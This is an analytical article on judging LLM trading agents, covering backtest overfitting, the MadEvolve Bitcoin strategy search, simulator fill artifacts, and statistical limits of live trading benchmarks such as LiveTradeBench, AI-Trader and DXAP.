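Comparing two rules on the same trades also removes much of the luck. The lab took 6,400 closed positions from June and July 2026 and calculated what each would have earned if the agent had closed it at a 2% loss or a 4% gain. In less than seven weeks of data, the fixed exit improved the result by 0.39% per position, with an interval from 0.21% to 0.57%. This was good evidence of an improvement but not of an edge, because none of the 16 exit rules the lab tried made the positions profitable overall.

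The builder should set the end date before a forward test starts. If someone checks an agent with no skill at ten evenly spaced points and stops at the first t-statistic beyond ±1.96, the chance of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 19%. One of DX Research Group's own p-values went from 0.0067 to 0.19 and then to 0.0277 as data came in. The model version also has to stay the same, which a builder can't always ensure. Ren and colleagues note that vendors update the models they host, so the agent that finishes a test may differ from the one that started it.

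### MadEvolve's gains on later Bitcoin data

The MadEvolve experiments by Kvasiuk and colleagues are the strongest evidence so far that an LLM search can find lasting improvements. The researchers used one-minute Bitcoin prices, fitted the forecast on 2022 and 2023, and let the search select programs by their profit in 2024. They then tested the selected programs on data from 1 January to 10 October 2025, which the search never used.

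The original strategy forecasts returns from three averages of recent returns, converts the forecast into a target position and places one limit order a minute. A limit order sets the worst price the trader will accept. The simulator fills a buy order in full if the price falls below the limit during the next minute. It charges a 0.015% fee plus estimated market impact.

| What the search could change | Sharpe ratio, 2024 | Sharpe ratio, 2025 | Profit, 2024 | Profit, 2025 | Share of profit kept |
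|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original strategy) | 4.81 | 3.82 | $83,000 | $47,000 | 57% |
| Target position | 4.83 | 4.45 | $533,000 | $271,000 | 51% |
| Order placement | 6.49 | 5.12 | $2,238,000 | $1,205,000 | 54% |
| Position and orders | 6.51 | 5.11 | $973,000 | $473,000 | 49% |
| Forecast, position and orders | 8.85 | 5.65 | $1,855,000 | $724,000 | 39% |
| Position and orders, using Claude Code | 4.91 | 3.54 | $584,000 | $340,000 | 58% |

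All four MadEvolve winners had a higher Sharpe ratio than the original in both 2024 and 2025. The joint run, which changed the forecast and the trading rules together, had the highest ratio in both years, so a builder choosing by the 2024 ratio would have picked it without looking at the 2025 test.

The joint strategy kept only 39% of its profit, but overfitting probably explains only part of the drop. The original strategy kept only 57%, even though the search had not fitted it to 2024. The test period was 23% shorter, so a strategy that earned the same amount every day would have kept 77%. The original's daily profit also fell by about a quarter, which suggests that 2025 was a harder year for this kind of trading.

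If the joint strategy had also kept 57%, it would have made about $1.05 million in 2025. It made 31% less, most likely because of overfitting. Its win rate also fell further, from 68.6% to 49.8%, while the original's fell from 65.3% to 60.1%.

The share of profit kept is a poor measure of whether a strategy improved. Claude Code's winning strategy kept 58%, the most in the table. It made more money than the original by trading more, but its Sharpe ratio in 2025 was lower.

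### Could the gains be chance?

To rule out chance, Kvasiuk and colleagues repeat their 2024 dollar comparison for 2025. They assume that a strategy without any improvement would earn about $47,000, with a standard deviation of $15,000. The joint strategy earned 45 standard deviations more than that.

This comparison has the same weakness as the earlier one, because the joint strategy traded 15 times as much as the original. Under the paper's formula for market impact, scaling the original up to that volume would alone have raised its 2025 profit to about $380,000, 22 standard deviations above what it actually made.

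The Sharpe ratio is a fairer comparison, and it rose from 3.82 to 5.65, a gain of 1.83. Over 283 days of round-the-clock trading, each ratio has a standard error of about 1.1. If the two errors were independent, the standard error of the difference would be 1.6, only slightly less than the gain. But both strategies traded Bitcoin on the same days, so their errors are probably positively correlated, which would make the standard error of the difference smaller. The gain would be significant at the 5% level if the strategies' daily returns had a correlation of about 0.66 or higher.

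The analyst can check this directly with a paired test. Each draw resamples whole days, as in White's test, and the analyst recalculates the difference between the two Sharpe ratios. If the original has the higher ratio in fewer than 2.5% of several thousand draws, luck is an unlikely explanation for the difference.

The other three runs cover the same 283 days, so they add less support than three runs over different periods would. Their Sharpe ratios rose by 0.62, 1.29 and 1.29.

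Whenever a new program took the lead on 2024 data in the joint search, Kvasiuk and colleagues also calculated its profit in 2025. That profit rose from $47,000 to $724,000 over the run, although one early leader lost money in 2025. The search therefore passes their check that later results should rise along with tuning scores. But profits would also have risen if positions had grown, so a curve of 2025 Sharpe ratios would be more persuasive.

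A separate search for forecasting inputs with Claude Code produced a forecast that lost $27,000 in 2025 with the original trading settings. After the same retuning as in the earlier forecast comparison, it made $235,000 with a Sharpe ratio of 5.27, while the original forecast, also retuned, made $103,000 with a ratio of 4.15. The difference between the two ratios is about one standard error of either.

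### A flaw that both periods share

The price data raises a more serious doubt, which testing on a later period from the same source can't settle. Each one-minute record combines trades from several exchanges. Kvasiuk and colleagues say the data contains artificial patterns that no single exchange has, and think these may explain why their forecasts did so well.

Suppose Bitcoin trades at $100,000 on one exchange and briefly at $99,950 on another. The combined record for that minute could show a low of $99,950 and a close of $100,000. The simulator would fill a buy order at $99,960 and then value the purchase at $100,000, although the two prices come from different exchanges. A program that learned to exploit such gaps in 2024 data would keep profiting from them in 2025 data.

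This explanation fits the results about as well as a real signal does. The forecast from the Claude Code search explained about five times as much of the variation in returns as the original forecast in both 2024 and 2025. The original strategy's Sharpe ratio of 4.81 is also suspiciously high for a rule based on three averages of recent returns in such a heavily traded market.

Slightly worse execution would erase the profits. In 2025 the joint strategy earned about 0.02% of every dollar it traded, so an extra cost of that size would have cancelled the gain. The order-placement run is probably the most exposed to this risk, because it tuned the orders that the simulator fills too easily.

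Kvasiuk and colleagues state that their results do not transfer directly to live trading. They do show that a search can improve a trading program inside a simulator and that much of the improvement persists in a later period. A few weeks of small real orders on one exchange would show whether the simulated fills are realistic.

### How earlier backtests held up

Researchers compared backtests with later results long before LLM agents existed. *All That Glitters Is Not Gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) studied 888 trading programs that amateurs and professionals had written and backtested on the website Quantopian. Each program had at least six months of later data. The backtest's Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance, equivalent to a correlation below 0.16.

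That figure probably makes the backtests look worse than they were. A Sharpe ratio measured over six months has a standard error of 1.4. If the programs' true ratios had a standard deviation of 0.5, even a backtest that measured each true ratio exactly would explain only about 11% of the variation in the ratios measured later.

They also found that the more backtests an author had run on a program, the larger the gap between its backtest and its later performance, which points more clearly to overfitting. Volatility and maximum drawdown in the backtest predicted later results better than the Sharpe ratio did. A machine-learning model that combined many features of the backtest explained 17% of the variation in later results on programs it had not seen.

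*Profit Mirage*, a study cited by Ren and colleagues, found that LLM agents' Sharpe ratios fell by 51% to 62% after the models' training cutoffs. Such a fall may come partly from the models having no memory of the later period, partly from overfitting and partly from a change in the market. The joint MadEvolve strategy's Sharpe ratio fell by 36% and the original strategy's by 21%.

### Forward tests in 2025 and 2026

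*Time Travel Is Cheating* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepFund, one of the first live benchmarks. It gave nine leading models simulated funds to manage in real time for a few weeks in spring 2025. Even DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost money.

Later tests covered more markets. *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) had 21 models divide a simulated account among 15 large US stocks and cash. The models also bet on ten questions at Polymarket, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. *AI-Trader* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) ran six models on US stocks, Chinese stocks and cryptocurrencies. The models had to find their own news, and the results include index benchmarks.

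Some agents have traded with real money. In Alpha Arena, a contest run by the company nof1, six models received $10,000 each. DX Terminal Pro was far larger, with 3,505 accounts. Its successor, DXAP, used mostly simulated accounts with live prices.

| Test | Dates | Trading costs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveTradeBench, US stocks | 18 August to 24 October 2025 | None | All 21 models gained, from 1.8% to 6.3% |
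| LiveTradeBench, Polymarket | Same | None | 4 of 21 gained; range −57.6% to +20.5% |
| AI-Trader, US stocks | 1 October to 7 November 2025 | None described | −0.1% to +9.6%; index fund +1.9% |
| AI-Trader, Chinese stocks | Same | None described | −3.9% to +1.3%; index +1.7% |
| AI-Trader, cryptocurrencies | 1 to 14 November 2025 | None described | −18.6% to −12.2%; index −14.3% |
| DX Terminal Pro, real money | 26 February to 18 March 2026 | 2.3% per trade | Median account lost 51%; 16.2% made money |
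| DXAP, mostly simulated money | From 8 June 2026 (69 days to 15 August) | 0.045% to 0.145% per trade, no slippage | Lost $217,000 by 26 July, at a uniform fee of 0.055% |

These results give little sign of a general trading edge. In AI-Trader, three of six models beat the index fund in the US, none did in China and one did in cryptocurrencies. LiveTradeBench's stock results look better, but its results table has no passive benchmark, so the gains may reflect a rising market.

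The real-money losses are hard to attribute to bad decisions. Buying and then selling a token in DX Terminal Pro cost about 4.5% in total, so roughly 30 trades of the whole account would have halved it even if prices had never moved. The agents could trade only 12 memecoins, a highly speculative kind of cryptocurrency, and the rules periodically eliminated the weakest one. Users as a group withdrew 92% of the currency they had deposited, so the median account doesn't represent what happened to the average dollar.

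Costs explain less of the losses at DXAP, where DX Research Group calculates that the agents would have lost $148,000 by 26 July even without fees. In a comparison ending on 15 August, 15% of the agent accounts active that week were in profit, compared with 53% in a sample of ordinary traders at the same exchange. That sample came from a leaderboard, which may have made the human traders look better than they are.

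Testing on live prices rules out knowledge of the future, but the simulated trading can still be unrealistic. DXAP's simulated orders filled at the current price without moving it, and the system closed failing positions about half as promptly as the real exchange would have. LiveTradeBench charged nothing for trading, which favours agents that rebalance often.

### Each day happens only once

Wang points out that a builder can't rerun a live test, whether for the same model or a new one. A model released in 2027 will never trade live on the days that decided the LiveTradeBench ranking. Two agents are comparable only if they traded on the same days, and a few of those days can largely determine the result.

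On 10 October 2025, US stocks fell sharply after President Trump threatened new tariffs on China. In AI-Trader, DeepSeek-V3.1 found the news, cut its technology holdings from about 99% of the account to 70% and avoided much of the fall. Fan and colleagues say this helped it stand out later. In LiveTradeBench, the same model was among that day's worst performers. The two tests differed in their stock lists, tools and trading frequency, so the result depended on much more than the model. *When Agents Trade* found the same in its live benchmark, Agent Market Arena.

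Gemini 2.5 Pro, which held a lot of cash, performed best in LiveTradeBench that day, but it had the second-lowest return on stocks over the whole 50 days.

Running more agents at once doesn't make a test longer. On 1 March 2026, 1,544 of the 3,454 active accounts in DX Terminal Pro bought the same token within one hour. All of them used the same model. A thousand such purchases are closer to one observation than to a thousand. At DXAP, treating every position as independent made the intervals about 2.5 times too narrow, so DX Research Group now uses the market day as its unit.

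To measure how much the exact starting time matters, the lab also ran pairs of identical agents on schedules 15 minutes apart. In one pair, one agent lost $88 and the other gained $21. In another, one gained $17 and the other lost $38, and in a third, one gained $9 and the other lost $75. Differences between agents that are smaller than these gaps are not evidence that one agent is better.

Yu and colleagues devised a check that works within a single short period. They recalculated each agent's return as if it had acted 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 days late. If the agent chose its holdings at random, the delay should make no difference on average. On Polymarket, the delay lowered returns by about 2%, which suggests that the agents responded to useful information. On stocks, a two-day delay raised returns by 0.03%, so the check gives little evidence that the timing of their stock trades helped.

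### Choosing the leader of a live table

Picking the best agent from a live ranking is another search. In LiveTradeBench, GPT-4.1 led the stock table with a Sharpe ratio of 2.64, while the average of the 21 models was 1.43. Over 50 trading days, a single model's Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 2.2. If all 21 models were equally good and their results had pairwise correlations of 0.9, the leader would typically finish about 1.3 above the average by luck. GPT-4.1 finished 1.2 above it. A correlation that high is plausible for accounts that can only buy the same 15 stocks.

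The AI-Trader ranking is no more reliable. MiniMax-M2 beat the US index fund by 7.7 percentage points over five and a half weeks. Its annualized volatility was 25%, so its return over that period had a standard deviation of about 8.5 points, although it shared part of that variation with the index. MiniMax-M2 also ranked first among the agents in the Chinese market and second in cryptocurrencies. Because the three markets differ, these results together are somewhat better evidence than one good result.

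Four models appeared in the US stock tests of both LiveTradeBench and AI-Trader, and the two tests overlapped for more than three weeks. GPT-5 had the highest return of the four in LiveTradeBench and DeepSeek-V3.1 the third highest, but those two swapped places in AI-Trader. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came second and Gemini 2.5 Flash last in both tests.

Yu and colleagues found almost no correlation between the models' Sharpe ratios on stocks and on Polymarket, and concluded that success in one market doesn't carry over to another. They also found a correlation of only 0.05 between the models' stock returns and their scores on LMArena, which ranks models by users' votes. Fan and colleagues similarly conclude that general intelligence doesn't automatically produce good trading. Both conclusions may be right, but tests this short can't establish them, because a ranking that mostly reflects luck will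 correlate weakly with any other measure, even one of real skill.

Past winners at DXAP did not reliably win again. The rank correlation between agents' results in consecutive periods was 0.018, and a second test gave 0.07. Neither was statistically significant. That does not rule out weak persistence, but a user who copied the recent leaders would have gained little.

Replaying recorded situations allows fairer comparisons between models. DX Research Group saved 416 decisions from seven days of live trading and gave each one to three leading models. On average, the models' choices fell short of the best achievable result by 2.63% to 2.64%, a difference far too small to rank them. The comparison was still useful for choosing a model, because one cost $204 to run through the full set and another cost $8. But a replay doesn't show how an agent's earlier trades would have changed its later choices.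 Models trained after those seven days may also have memorized what happened in the market.

A builder who wants to use a live ranking can freeze the top-ranked agent and test it on the months that follow. Only those months count as its forward test, and any change to the agent restarts the test.
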